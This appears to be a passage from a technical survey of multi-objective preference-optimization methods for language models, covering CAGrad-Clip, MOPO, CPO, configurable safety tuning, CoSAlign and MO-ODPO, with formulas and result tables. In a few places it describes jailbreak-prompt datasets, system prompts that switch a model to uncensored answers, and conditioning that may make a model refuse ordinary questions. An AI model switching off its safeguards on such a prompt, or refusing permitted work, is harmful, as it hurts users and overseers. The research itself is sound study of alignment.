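Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the user's weights. They introduced CAGrad-Clip, a variant of conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which Bo Liu and others developed in 2021 for networks that learn several tasks. It starts from the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$ and adds a correction:

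$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\, \frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}, \qquad \tilde G = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the length of the correction. The coefficients $p_i$ add up to one and minimize $G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|$, where $G_p = \sum_i p_i g_i$. Ordinary CAGrad uses $G_p$ for the correction. The resulting update is the best direction near $g_0$ for whichever objective improves least. Chen and colleagues found that this could favour a low-priority objective too strongly, so they cap each $p_i$ at the user's weight $w_i$.

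In the two-vector example, the correction uses only the second objective's gradient. At $c = 0.4$, the direction becomes $(1.0, 0.6)$, and the second loss rises by 0.4 instead of 1.2. At $c = 0.8$, it becomes $(0.6, 1.0)$, and both losses fall. Chen and colleagues used both values, depending on the model. The cap makes no difference here because a correction built from one gradient has the same direction whatever its coefficient.

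The cap matters when the correction mixes several gradients. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with weights of 0.05 and 0.95 and two prompts on which the objectives always disagree.

| Stage and method | Loss 1 (weight 0.05) | Loss 2 (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 1 step, weighted sum | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 1 step, CAGrad | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
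| 1 step, CAGrad-Clip | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 100 steps, weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 100 steps, CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 100 steps, CAGrad-Clip | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

On the first step, only the uncapped version improved both objectives. The cap made the weighted loss fall faster but worsened the minor objective. After 100 steps, the plain weighted sum had the lowest weighted loss of the three.

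Chen and colleagues prove that any point to which CAGrad-Clip converges is a critical point of the weighted loss, meaning a point where its gradient is zero. Plain loss weighting looks for the same points. So CAGrad-Clip changes the route that training takes but not its target, and with perfect training both methods would average labels in the same way. Any advantage has to come from stopping before convergence or from reaching a different critical point, which is possible because a language model's loss has many. (The proof also assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.)

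The route does seem to matter in practice. Chen and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using human labels for quality and counting the shorter summary in each pair as the winner on conciseness. The two labels disagreed on 60 percent of the 92,858 pairs. Over five sets of weights, CAGrad-Clip had a better front than plain loss weighting on both a Qwen and a Llama model. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, it was the only method tested that also improved the Llama model's conciseness. This front measures how strongly a model favours the winning summary in held-out pairs. CAGrad-Clip also had the better front when two judge models scored newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness.

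The safety results were more mixed. With GPT-5.1 as judge, CAGrad-Clip's answers won 79 percent of comparisons with a baseline in one setting and only 43 percent in another. The judge's instructions put harmlessness first, and at high harmlessness weights CAGrad-Clip's answers were slightly less harmless but gained more in helpfulness.

The other baseline in these experiments was AMoPO, which Qi Liu and others published in 2025. It trains on several preference losses without a reward model or a reference model, and adjusts the balance between them using the model's confidence in its own text. Chen and colleagues object that its objective is still a weighted combination of losses, so gradients can still conflict. With both AMoPO and CAGrad-Clip, the user chooses the weights before training and must train again to change them.

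### MOPO: minimum levels instead of weights

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, replace the weights with thresholds. Their method, MOPO, maximizes one primary objective and keeps the others above set levels. For a given prompt, let $\bar p(y)$ be the chance that answer $y$ beats an answer drawn from a comparison model on the primary objective, and let $\bar q_k(y)$ be the same chance on secondary objective $k$. The problem is

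$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar p(y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\bar q_k(y)] \ge b_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. The solution has a familiar form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar p(y) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, \bar q_k(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

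Each multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ rises while objective $k$ is below its threshold and falls while it is above, much like the multiplier in *Safe RLHF*. MOPO then trains the language model to imitate answers from the dataset, weighting each by the exponential factor. Estimates from a limited dataset may be too optimistic, so MOPO compares each threshold with a deliberately low estimate of $\bar q_k$.

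MOPO trains only on which answer wins on each objective, without scores. Like loss weighting, it therefore cannot account for how much worse the losing answer is.

Trainers seldom know in advance which thresholds are achievable. The practical version of MOPO therefore sets each threshold $b_k$ to a fixed fraction of the level an earlier version of the model reached, and resets it the same way at regular intervals. This slows any decline in a secondary objective but doesn't hold it at a level the trainer chose. If the fraction were 0.9, ten resets could in the worst case lower the threshold to 35 percent of its initial value.

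Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with MODPO on five language models and four pairs of objectives. MOPO's main version scored higher on both objectives in all 20 combinations of model and objective pair. The researchers also compared methods for training Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on three objectives. These methods included Rewards-in-Context, which puts reward scores in the prompt, and PARM, which uses a reward model that takes the objective weights as input.

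| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

MOPO was best on two objectives, but PARM was ahead on harmlessness, so neither dominated the other. Public reward models produced all these scores.

Agnihotri and colleagues state that MOPO needs reward models only for evaluation. But MOPO needs a label on every objective for each pair, and the Anthropic dataset they used has human labels for helpfulness or harmlessness and none for humour. The missing labels probably came from the same reward models that were used to evaluate the results. If so, MOPO also needed reward models to prepare its training data, even though its loss doesn't use them.

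A trained MOPO model takes no weights or thresholds as input. Agnihotri and colleagues consider this an advantage, because users rarely know what a request for 60 percent helpfulness and 40 percent safety would mean. They traced a Pareto front by varying the threshold, producing a different model for each point.

### When thresholds reach trade-offs that weights cannot

Agnihotri and colleagues motivate thresholds with invented problems in which an answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1. In one, the two rewards for a particular prompt are $y^2$ and $-\log(1+y)$. Any weighted sum of these is highest at $y = 0$ or $y = 1$, so no choice of weights selects a number in between. Maximizing the first reward with a threshold of $-0.35$ on the second selects a $y$ of about 0.41, where the first reward is 0.17.

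However, a language model can vary its answer. A policy that picks 0 half the time and 1 the other half, the two answers that weights could select, has an average second reward of about $-0.35$, like the intermediate answer that only a threshold could select. Its average first reward is 0.5 instead of 0.17, so the random policy is better than the intermediate answer.

In the ideal case, any solution that can be reached by setting thresholds can also be reached by choosing weights. If a trainer can build two policies, choosing between them at random is also a policy, and its average rewards lie on the straight line between theirs. The set of attainable averages is therefore convex, so the Pareto front never curves inward. Adding a KL penalty keeps the problem concave, so for any threshold that some policy can exceed, some set of weights still gives the same solution. These weights appear in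 MOPO's formula, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the optimal policy for a weight of 1 on the primary objective and $\lambda_k$ on each of the others.

Thresholds can still be much easier to set than weights. Suppose one answer has rewards of $(1, 0)$, another has $(0, 1)$, and the reference model gives them equal probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.52 on the first objective makes the model choose the first answer 60 percent of the time, and a weight of 0.6 raises that to 88 percent. A trainer who wants an average reward of at least 0.4 on the second objective could set that threshold directly, but would have to find the weight of 0.52 by trial and error.

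A network of limited size may not be able to reproduce a random choice between two others, so the front of trained models, unlike the ideal front, can have non-convex regions. Chen and colleagues mention a classical remedy, the ε-constraint method, which optimizes one objective under limits on the rest. MOPO states its problem this way but solves it by adjusting multipliers, so each step still optimizes a weighted sum. In a non-convex region, it might oscillate between the two sides instead of settling at the threshold. Agnihotri and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of MOPO to future work.

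A threshold on an average also does not guarantee that each answer meets it. The 60/40 policy meets its threshold even though 60 percent of its answers score zero on the second objective. In MOPO's length experiment, the average length was within the required range, but individual answers could be outside it. A trainer who wants every answer to be safe has to apply the threshold to each answer, as Meta did for *Llama 2*, which requires scoring each one.

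### Buying labels one objective at a time

Reward-free methods all depend on separate labels for each objective. OGC-DPO, which chooses the labels to buy, treats every combination of a pair and an objective as a separate purchase and ranks the possible purchases by

$$u_k(z) = \big|\,q(z) - p_k(z)\,\big| \cdot \|\phi(z)\|_{V_k^{-1}}$$

Here $z$ is a pair, $q(z)$ is the current model's preference for the first answer, and $p_k(z)$ is the predicted label on objective $k$. A label that would only confirm the model's current preference therefore ranks low. The second factor depends on $\phi(z)$, the direction in which the pair would push the model's parameters. The matrix $V_k$ records which directions earlier labels on objective $k$ have covered, and the factor is small if they have already covered $\phi(z)$.

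OGC-DPO gets the predictions $p_k$ from a small adapter for each objective, which it trains with DPO on the labels collected so far. These adapters are auxiliary reward models, but the method needs no external reward model to choose which labels to collect.

The experiments collected 1,800 labels in six rounds of 300, with the first round chosen at random. OGC-DPO then trained the model using CAGrad-Clip with equal weights, so it too produces one fixed compromise. The table shows how much higher its average reward was than that of random selection with the same number of labels. Rewards on PKU-SafeRLHF have a different scale from those on the other two datasets.

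| Dataset | Objectives | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2 | +1.35 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | +0.32 | +0.65 | +0.24 |
| HelpSteer | 5 | +0.09 | +0.29 | +0.11 |

The weaker objective benefited most. For Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, the lower of the two rewards rose from 3.79 with random selection to 7.66 with OGC-DPO. Several of the gains on the other two datasets are no larger than the variation between evaluation runs.

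Public reward models, rather than people, supplied every label the method requested in these experiments. PKU-SafeRLHF used the *Safe RLHF* reward and cost models, and the other two datasets used ArmoRM. The same models graded the final answers.

The way the oracle turned scores into labels may explain the small gains with four and five objectives. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, the oracle preferred the first answer with probability $\sigma(R_0 - R_1)$, where $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the two answers' raw scores. ArmoRM's raw scores lie mostly between 0 and 1, so even a large gap gives a noisy label. For example, when asked whether a banana or a cabbage is clothing, one model answered that neither is, which scored 0.81 for following instructions, and another answered "Banana is clothing", which scored 0.16. The second answer would still win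 34 percent of the time. Most gaps are much smaller, so many labels on these two datasets must have been nearly random.

This also affects how much weight to give the earlier finding that leaving out conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine settings. The OGC-DPO variant in that test used the same budget but selected only pairs where all the objectives agreed. The clearest drops were for Qwen and Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the score gaps are large enough to give reliable labels. Without the restriction, conflicting pairs made up 50 to 60 percent of OGC-DPO's selections on that dataset. The labels on such a pair contradict each other, so at least one will tend to disagree with the model's preference.

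Models can learn more from some conflicting pairs than from others. In one pair about building a phishing website, one answer refuses and offers help with collecting user data legitimately, while the other only refuses. The first leads by 16.87 on helpfulness and trails by 6.19 on harmlessness, so the model can learn from this pair to be much more useful with a modest loss of safety. Another pair consists of two nearly identical refusals to give a senator's home address, whose scores differ by 0.25 on one objective and by 2.69 in the opposite direction on the other. A filter that removes all conflicts would discard both pairs. Li and colleagues also saw conflicts as harmful, but their remedy was new answers that do well on every objective, which add information instead of removing it.

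OGC-DPO's savings with human raters would depend on how the raters work. Its budget counts every label equally, including a second label on a pair that someone has already judged. But a rater who has just read two long answers can judge them on another objective with little extra effort. If one reading supplied all the labels, it would make more sense to choose pairs and label each on every objective.

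## Conditioning DPO on target ratings or written instructions

MGDA-Decoupled, CAGrad-Clip and MOPO each produce a model with one fixed compromise between objectives. A single model can make different compromises if its prompt also describes the kind of answer the user wants, with a target rating such as "Helpfulness: 5" or an instruction such as "avoid illegal content". The loss is still DPO's, but the preferred answer now depends on the description, so the same two answers can appear twice in the training data with opposite labels.

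### Controllable Preference Optimization

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, trained a model to aim for requested ratings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their method, CPO, starts with a supervised stage in which the model learns to write an answer from a prompt that includes that answer's ratings. Rewards-in-Context uses only this kind of supervised training. CPO adds a DPO stage, which requires a rule for deciding which of two answers better fits the request.

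Let $p_i$ be an answer's rating on objective $i$, and $c_i$ the target for that objective if the prompt contains one. The answer's score is

$$R(y, c) = \sum_i \omega_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} -\lambda_i\,|p_i - c_i| & \text{if the prompt sets a target for } i \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer loses points for missing a target in either direction and gains points for high ratings on the uncontrolled objectives. The answer with the higher score is the preferred one in each pair. Training uses the DPO loss with the targets added to the prompt for both the trained and reference models. Guo and colleagues gave the three objectives equal weights $\omega_i$ and set $\lambda_i$ to 0.5.

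Suppose answer A is rated 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and answer B is rated 2 and 4. The scores below omit the weights, which are equal.

| Targets in the prompt | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | A |
| Helpfulness 5 | 3 | 2.5 | A |
| Helpfulness 4 | 2.5 | 3 | B |
| Helpfulness 2 | 1.5 | 4 | B |
| Helpfulness 5, honesty 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | A |

At a helpfulness target of 4, B wins even though A is closer to the target. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a point of distance from the target lowers the score by half as much as a point of honesty raises it. The label therefore changes at a target of 4.5, whereas with distance alone it would change at 3.5, midway between the two ratings. Guo and colleagues found that a larger $\lambda$ made the model follow targets more closely, while the quality of its answers first rose and then fell. They recommend about 0.4.

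### How closely the answers follow the ratings

The base model was Mistral-7B, and the DPO stage used 120,000 pairs. CPO doesn't train a scorer, but GPT-4 supplied nearly all the ratings and so acted as an auxiliary reward model. The helpfulness and honesty ratings came from UltraFeedback. For harmlessness, Guo and colleagues built the UltraSafety dataset, which has 3,000 harmful instructions, each with a jailbreak prompt and four answers that GPT-4 marked as harmful or harmless. They also used human comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, treating the winner as harmless and the loser as harmful, which is a strong assumption because both answers in a pair may be harmful.

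The table shows the scores, out of 10, that GPT-4 gave to answers to standard test questions at each requested rating. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also ran plain DPO after the supervised stage.

| Requested rating | Helpfulness, supervised stage only | Helpfulness, plain DPO added | Helpfulness, CPO | Honesty, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 | 6.86 |
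| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 8.80 |

Plain DPO removed most of the steerability that the model had learned in the supervised stage, because the better answer is labelled as preferred whatever the request. CPO restored that steerability and widened its range. On harmlessness, which had only two levels, CPO's score rose from 1.56 at the low setting to 7.64 at the high one, while plain DPO's fell from 7.5 to 7.2.

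Scores change unevenly as the requested rating rises, though. Helpfulness jumps by more than three points between requests of 2 and 3 but barely moves between 4 and 5. Honesty falls slightly between 2 and 3. Most of CPO's extra range comes from much worse answers at low ratings, which few users want. At a request of 5, CPO scores only 0.09 points higher on helpfulness than the version with plain DPO.

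### The trade-off results

Guo and colleagues report that CPO beats other methods on all three objectives at once. Its average score was 7.69, compared with 6.38 for plain DPO and 6.71 for Curry-DPO, a variant that trains on one objective after another. But they changed the request for each test, asking for helpfulness on the helpfulness test, honesty on the honesty test and harmlessness on the jailbreak test. The results differ when the request stays the same across all three tests.

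| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| CPO, helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| CPO, honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| CPO, harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

When the target ratings are fixed, CPO at best matches Curry-DPO on average. The 7.69 would be a fair estimate for a product that recognized jailbreak attempts and changed the targets in response, but it doesn't show that a single set of targets eases the conflict between objectives. The main comparison has no entry for a model with all three targets at 5. In one encouraging example, the model was asked how to hide money from the police. It listed offshore accounts and shell companies when the prompt set helpfulness and honesty to 5, and suggested legal ways to protect wealth when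 the prompt also set harmlessness to 5.

GPT-4 both rated the training answers and graded the tests, which could bias the results in CPO's favour. Human annotators' scores for a sample of CPO's answers were within 0.2 points of GPT-4's on each test, so a large bias seems unlikely.

### Opposite instructions and reversed labels

A model can learn to follow such requests without any numerical ratings. *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) proposes Configurable Safety Tuning (CST), in which a language model answers a risky question, criticizes its answer and writes a safe revision. The revision is the preferred response when the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) calls for a harmless assistant, and the original answer is preferred when it calls for an uncensored one. The second preference is the first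 one reversed, so it requires no extra labeling.

Exact reversal also forces the model to use the instruction. If the model ignored it, the two opposite labels would cancel, as they do in loss weighting when two equally weighted objectives disagree on a pair. The model can learn from the pair only by making its preference depend on the instruction. Data without reversals do not force this. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) reports that in the one earlier dataset with context-dependent preferences, the preferred answer was usually the same with and without the context. The paper addresses this with a dataset of over 20,000 examples, generated by GPT-4 Turbo, in which every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference.

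Gallego tested CST on two chat models with adversarial prompts and used GPT-4 to classify the answers. Each score is the share of answers that matched the instruction.

| Model | Harmless instruction | Uncensored instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B, original | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| OpenHermes 7B, plain DPO | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| OpenHermes 7B, CST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, original | 0.88 | 0.65 |
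| SOLAR 10.7B, plain DPO | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SOLAR 10.7B, CST | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Plain DPO, trained on the same pairs but only under the harmless instruction, still made the models refuse under the uncensored one, so what a model learns under one prompt spreads to others. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) measures this spread for answers that fail one prompt but satisfy another. After DPO on ordinary pairs alone, the model ranked such an answer first under the prompt it satisfies only 7 percent of the time on one test set and 9 percent on another. Adding reversed pairs raised both figures to 62 percent, whereas duplicating ordinary pairs had no effect. The best share of reversed pairs was about 20 percent, and at 30 percent the model did worse on an instruction-following benchmark.

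Reversing an instruction can also remove a conflict between objectives. Suppose a prompt sets six requirements, and one answer meets the first four while another meets the last three. Labeling the first answer as the winner could teach the model to avoid meeting the last two requirements. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) proposes replacing each requirement that the first answer fails with its opposite. A limit of fewer than 200 words would become a minimum of 200. The first answer then meets all six requirements and the second only one, so ranking them doesn't require weighing one requirement against another. This works for pass-or-fail requirements about length or format, but it makes less sense for honesty, because no user should get a dishonest answer.

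### Written levels and written rules

CST has only two settings. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) adds levels in between. Gallego starts from a rubric, a written list of criteria for a style, and asks a stronger model to write answers that would earn a low, moderate or extremely high score on it. The model also condenses each rubric and level into an instruction of two or three sentences. Each pair of answers then gets two preference labels, one under each answer's instruction. Nobody has to rate the training answers, because each is written to a target score. Gallego checked that the stronger models could hit their targets. Their answers to requests for a low score averaged 14 and 23 out of 100 from an independent judge model.

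After training on 900 examples, five models produced output in the requested range more often. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy rose from 60 to 83 percent, and the smallest gain was from 68 to 77 percent. Before this training, the models scored 52 to 68 percent because they could already follow ordinary instructions. The tests used new writing tasks but the same rubrics and instructions as the training data, so they don't show whether a model could follow a new rubric.

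Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of that kind for safety rules in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. They argue that ratings like CPO's are too coarse for real policies. A game studio, for example, might allow blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Their method, CoSAlign, puts a written policy in the system prompt and gives each answer an error score. Each type of risky content in the answer adds a small penalty $\alpha$ if the policy allows it and a large penalty $\beta$ if the policy forbids it. Failing to address the question adds a medium penalty $\gamma$. A violent scene therefore gets a lower error score than a refusal if the policy allows violence ($\alpha < \gamma$), and a higher one if the policy forbids it ($\gamma < \beta$). Language models judge which risks an answer contains and whether it addresses the question.

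Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 122,000 such pairs. Their control score adds an answer's helpfulness, rated from 0 to 1, if the answer complies with the policy and subtracts it if not.

| Version of the model | Score, familiar policies | Score, new policies | Helpful but forbidden, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and five examples in the prompt, no training | 0.217 | 0.141 | 3.0% |
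| Supervised training only | 0.238 | 0.189 | 15.8% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 0.408 | 0.293 | 8.0% |

The new policies involved weapons, drugs or sexual content, which the researchers had left out of the training policies. Supervised training made the model more willing to answer, including when it shouldn't, and the DPO stage halved the rate of forbidden answers. The losing answers seem to matter because the model learns from them what a policy does and doesn't allow. On five realistic policies written by safety specialists, human raters still found that 8 percent of the final model's answers were helpful but broke the policy. A developer who needs a firm limit would have to filter the output.

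### Conditioning on a quality score

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, use conditioning mainly to make DPO learn more from its data. If two answers score 9 and 8 out of 10, plain DPO pushes the second one down, although it is nearly as good. They therefore put a goal score $g$ in the prompt and judge an answer with actual score $r$ by

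$$R(x, y, g) = -\big(g - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Each pair enters the dataset twice, with a different target rating $g$ each time. If the answers are rated $r_1 = 9$ and $r_2 = 8$, the first is preferred when $g = 9$ and the second when $g = 8$. For any other target, the first answer's margin over the second would be $(r_1 - r_2)(2g - r_1 - r_2)$, which changes sign at $g = 8.5$, halfway between the two ratings. After training, the user always asks for a 10. Few answers in the data are rated that highly, so the model has to extrapolate from the difference between an 8 and a 9.

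Training on UltraFeedback with GPT-4's scores, reward-augmented DPO improved all five models tested, as measured by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to general instructions. For Qwen2 7B, the rate was 20.9 percent before training, 21.5 percent after plain DPO and 31.2 percent after reward-augmented DPO. Relabelling only half of the original pairs, which keeps the dataset at its original size, still produced 29.6 percent, so doubling the data explains little of the gain.

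The steering effect was smaller. The same Qwen model reached 28.7 percent when asked for an 8 and 25.6 percent when asked for a 6. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the single score with five scores from the ArmoRM reward model, for qualities such as honesty and complexity. A Llama model trained this way reached 56.6 percent, compared with 53.7 percent for a strong baseline that used the same reward model. This comparison measured overall quality, not whether changing one of the five scores changed the matching quality in the answers.

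Their labelling rule needs no parameters like CPO's $\omega$ and $\lambda$, even with five scores, because each goal is the exact set of scores that one of the two answers received. That answer is at distance zero from the goal, so it is preferred under any distance measure. But the rule has no term that favours high ratings on objectives missing from the prompt.

### What a target cannot express

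CPO conditions the model on a level for each objective, CST on a direction, and reward-augmented DPO on the quality of the answer. None of these inputs specifies how much one objective counts relative to another, unlike the weights in HyperDPO, Panacea and MO-ODPO.

The difference appears when no available answer meets every target. Take two answers with helpfulness and harmlessness ratings of (5, 1) and (3, 4). For a target of (5, 5), they miss by 4 and 3 points in total, so the second ranks higher. A user who gives helpfulness a weight above 0.6 would prefer the first, but cannot raise the helpfulness target because it is already at its maximum. The user could instead lower the harmlessness target to 2, so that the first answer misses by 1 point and the second by 4. But this requires some knowledge of which combinations of ratings the model can achieve, and it means asking for a more harmful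 answer when the user only wanted to give harmlessness less priority.

Target levels are better suited than weights to qualities that can be excessive. A user who wants an explanation of medium length or moderate complexity can ask for it directly by setting a target. In a weighted sum of rewards, a positive weight on length favours longer answers, other things being equal, and a negative weight favours shorter ones, so a medium length can result only from competition with other objectives.

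### When ratings are missing

CPO's formula needs a rating for every objective on every answer, even for objectives the prompt doesn't mention, because the sum includes them all. Real datasets rarely have all these ratings. Helpfulness and harmlessness labels usually come from different prompts, and human raters often only compare answers. CPO's own sources have helpfulness and honesty ratings in one dataset and harmlessness ratings in another. Guo and colleagues also trained on requests for all three ratings at once, so GPT-4 presumably filled some of the gaps. The simplest solution is to have a capable model rate everything, which only has to be done once, but that model's judgement then limits how good the steering can be.

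A trainer could instead leave the missing objectives out of both the prompt and the score. The model might then learn what a rating means only on certain kinds of prompt. If harmlessness ratings appear only with dangerous requests, the model may learn to treat a harmlessness target of 5 as an instruction to refuse. That would explain why CPO's helpfulness on ordinary questions fell to 4.09 under this target, though Guo and colleagues didn't test this. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* shows that training can work when pairs are labeled on only some objectives, but its model takes no targets as input.

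A trained scorer can also fill the gaps. MODPO fits each reward on its own dataset and then applies it to any answer. Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025), in *MOSLIM*, do the same for rating targets, with one classifier that predicts an answer's level on all three of CPO's objectives. They drop CPO's supervised stage because, they argue, developers use it to teach skills such as mathematics, where a harmlessness rating has little meaning. Instead, their model writes new answers during training, and the classifier's predictions are used to reward it for matching the requested levels, ignoring objectives that the prompt leaves out. In the version trained with online DPO, raising the requested helpfulness from 1 to 5 raised the measured score from 2.5 to 3.8, while harmlessness moved only from 0.72 to 0.77. With five levels for helpfulness and honesty, the classifier predicted the right level only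 29 percent of the time at seven billion parameters and 38 percent at 72 billion.

If the data contain only comparisons, a DPO-trained model's implicit rewards can serve as the scores. In the reward-augmented experiments, Qwen2 7B was first trained with plain DPO, and its implicit rewards then replaced GPT-4's scores in a second run from the original model. The win rate was 32.6 percent, slightly better than with GPT-4's scores. With separate comparisons for each objective, a trainer could in principle repeat this for each one and score every answer on all of them. But an implicit reward differs from the true reward by $\beta \log Z(x)$, which varies by prompt. It can rank two answers to the same prompt, but an 8 on one prompt need not mean the same quality as an 8 on another. A user who requests a particular score needs it to mean the same quality on every prompt.

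## MO-ODPO: online DPO conditioned on objective weights

Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO) trains a single model that takes objective weights in its prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues at Google presented it at the 2025 AAAI conference in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Unlike CPO, which needs a dataset with ratings of every answer on every objective, MO-ODPO needs only prompts, because the model writes new answers during training and a separate explicit reward model for each objective scores them. Training uses the scores only to compare two answers to the same prompt, so an 8 on one prompt need not mean the same quality as an 8 on another.

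### One training step

Each step starts with a prompt $x$.

1. The trainer draws objective weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ at random from a Dirichlet distribution and rounds them to one decimal place.
2. A short instruction containing the weights, such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2", goes in front of the prompt to make the full input $x'$.
3. The current model writes two answers to $x'$.
4. Each reward model scores both answers. The reward models see only the original prompt $x$, so the requested weights can't influence their scores.
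5. The answer with the higher weighted score, $s(y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)$, becomes the preferred answer.
6. The trainer updates the model with the ordinary DPO loss for this pair, using $x'$ as the prompt.

The reference model reads the weights too, although Gupta and colleagues got the same results when it read only the plain prompt.

Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.8.

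| Helpfulness weight | Harmlessness weight | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.56 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.59 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | B |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.74 | B |

The label changes at a helpfulness weight of 0.6. With 0.8 in the prompt, training makes A more likely relative to B, and with 0.2 it does the opposite. A model can fit both labels only by using the weights in the prompt. In practice, the same pair will hardly ever appear with both labels, because each prompt gets one draw of weights per epoch and the model generates new answers each time. CST includes every pair with both labels, but an MO-ODPO model has to learn the effect of the weights from different prompts.

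MO-ODPO uses DPO's loss, but explicit reward models produce every label, so it loses DPO's main advantage of not needing a separate reward model. Its update is still simpler than reinforcement learning's, but Gupta and colleagues report that an epoch takes about 5.2 hours, compared with 4.4 for reinforcement learning. The quality of the reward models also limits the result. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a comparison of preference-training methods, finds that the quality of a learned reward model is critical to online training.

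In return, the trainer regains most of the flexibility of explicit rewards. Each reward model can be trained on its own dataset, and a rule or classifier can replace a learned reward. The labelling step can use any method of ranking two answers, so a trainer could add a safety threshold there, though Gupta and colleagues tested only weighted sums. After training, a user can change the weights by editing the prompt, but adding a new objective requires another scorer and another training run.

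### The gap between the scores

MO-ODPO applies the weights to the scores before it compares the answers, so the size of the gap on each objective still affects which answer it prefers. In the earlier poison example, MO-ODPO, like MORLHF, prefers the harmful answer only when the helpfulness weight is above about 0.91. Loss weighting starts to prefer it at 0.68.

The label doesn't record the size of the overall lead. A leads by 0.2 when the helpfulness weight is 0.8, and B leads by 0.4 when the weight is 0.2. An answer that led by only 0.001 would get the same label as one that led by 0.4, and at the start of training the loss would push equally hard on both pairs.

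Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is 0.2 higher than the other's wins about 55 percent of comparisons, and DPO converges to an implicit reward difference of 0.2. MO-ODPO always labels the higher-reward answer the winner, so the loss keeps falling as the implicit reward difference grows. How far the model moves therefore depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the length of training instead of on the reward gap.

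A trainer could restore the score gap by drawing each label at random, preferring the first answer with probability $\sigma(s(y_1) - s(y_2))$. But with rewards between 0 and 1, these probabilities would be close to 50/50, as happened with ArmoRM's scores in OGC-DPO's experiments. It would probably be better to fit the implicit reward differences directly to the score differences, as MODPO does when its labels are random. Gupta and colleagues mention other pairwise losses as future work, but the ones they name also normally use only the order of the two scores.

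For a single prompt, the order of the answers is enough to identify the best one, but the gaps between their scores matter when a model has to generalize across prompts. A change in style might improve nine answers out of ten by 0.05 and make the tenth worse by 0.9, as with rare but serious safety failures. The average score falls by 0.045, so reinforcement learning would discourage the change. But the new style wins nine comparisons out of ten, so labels that record only the order would encourage it, unless the model can recognize the tenth case and treat it differently.

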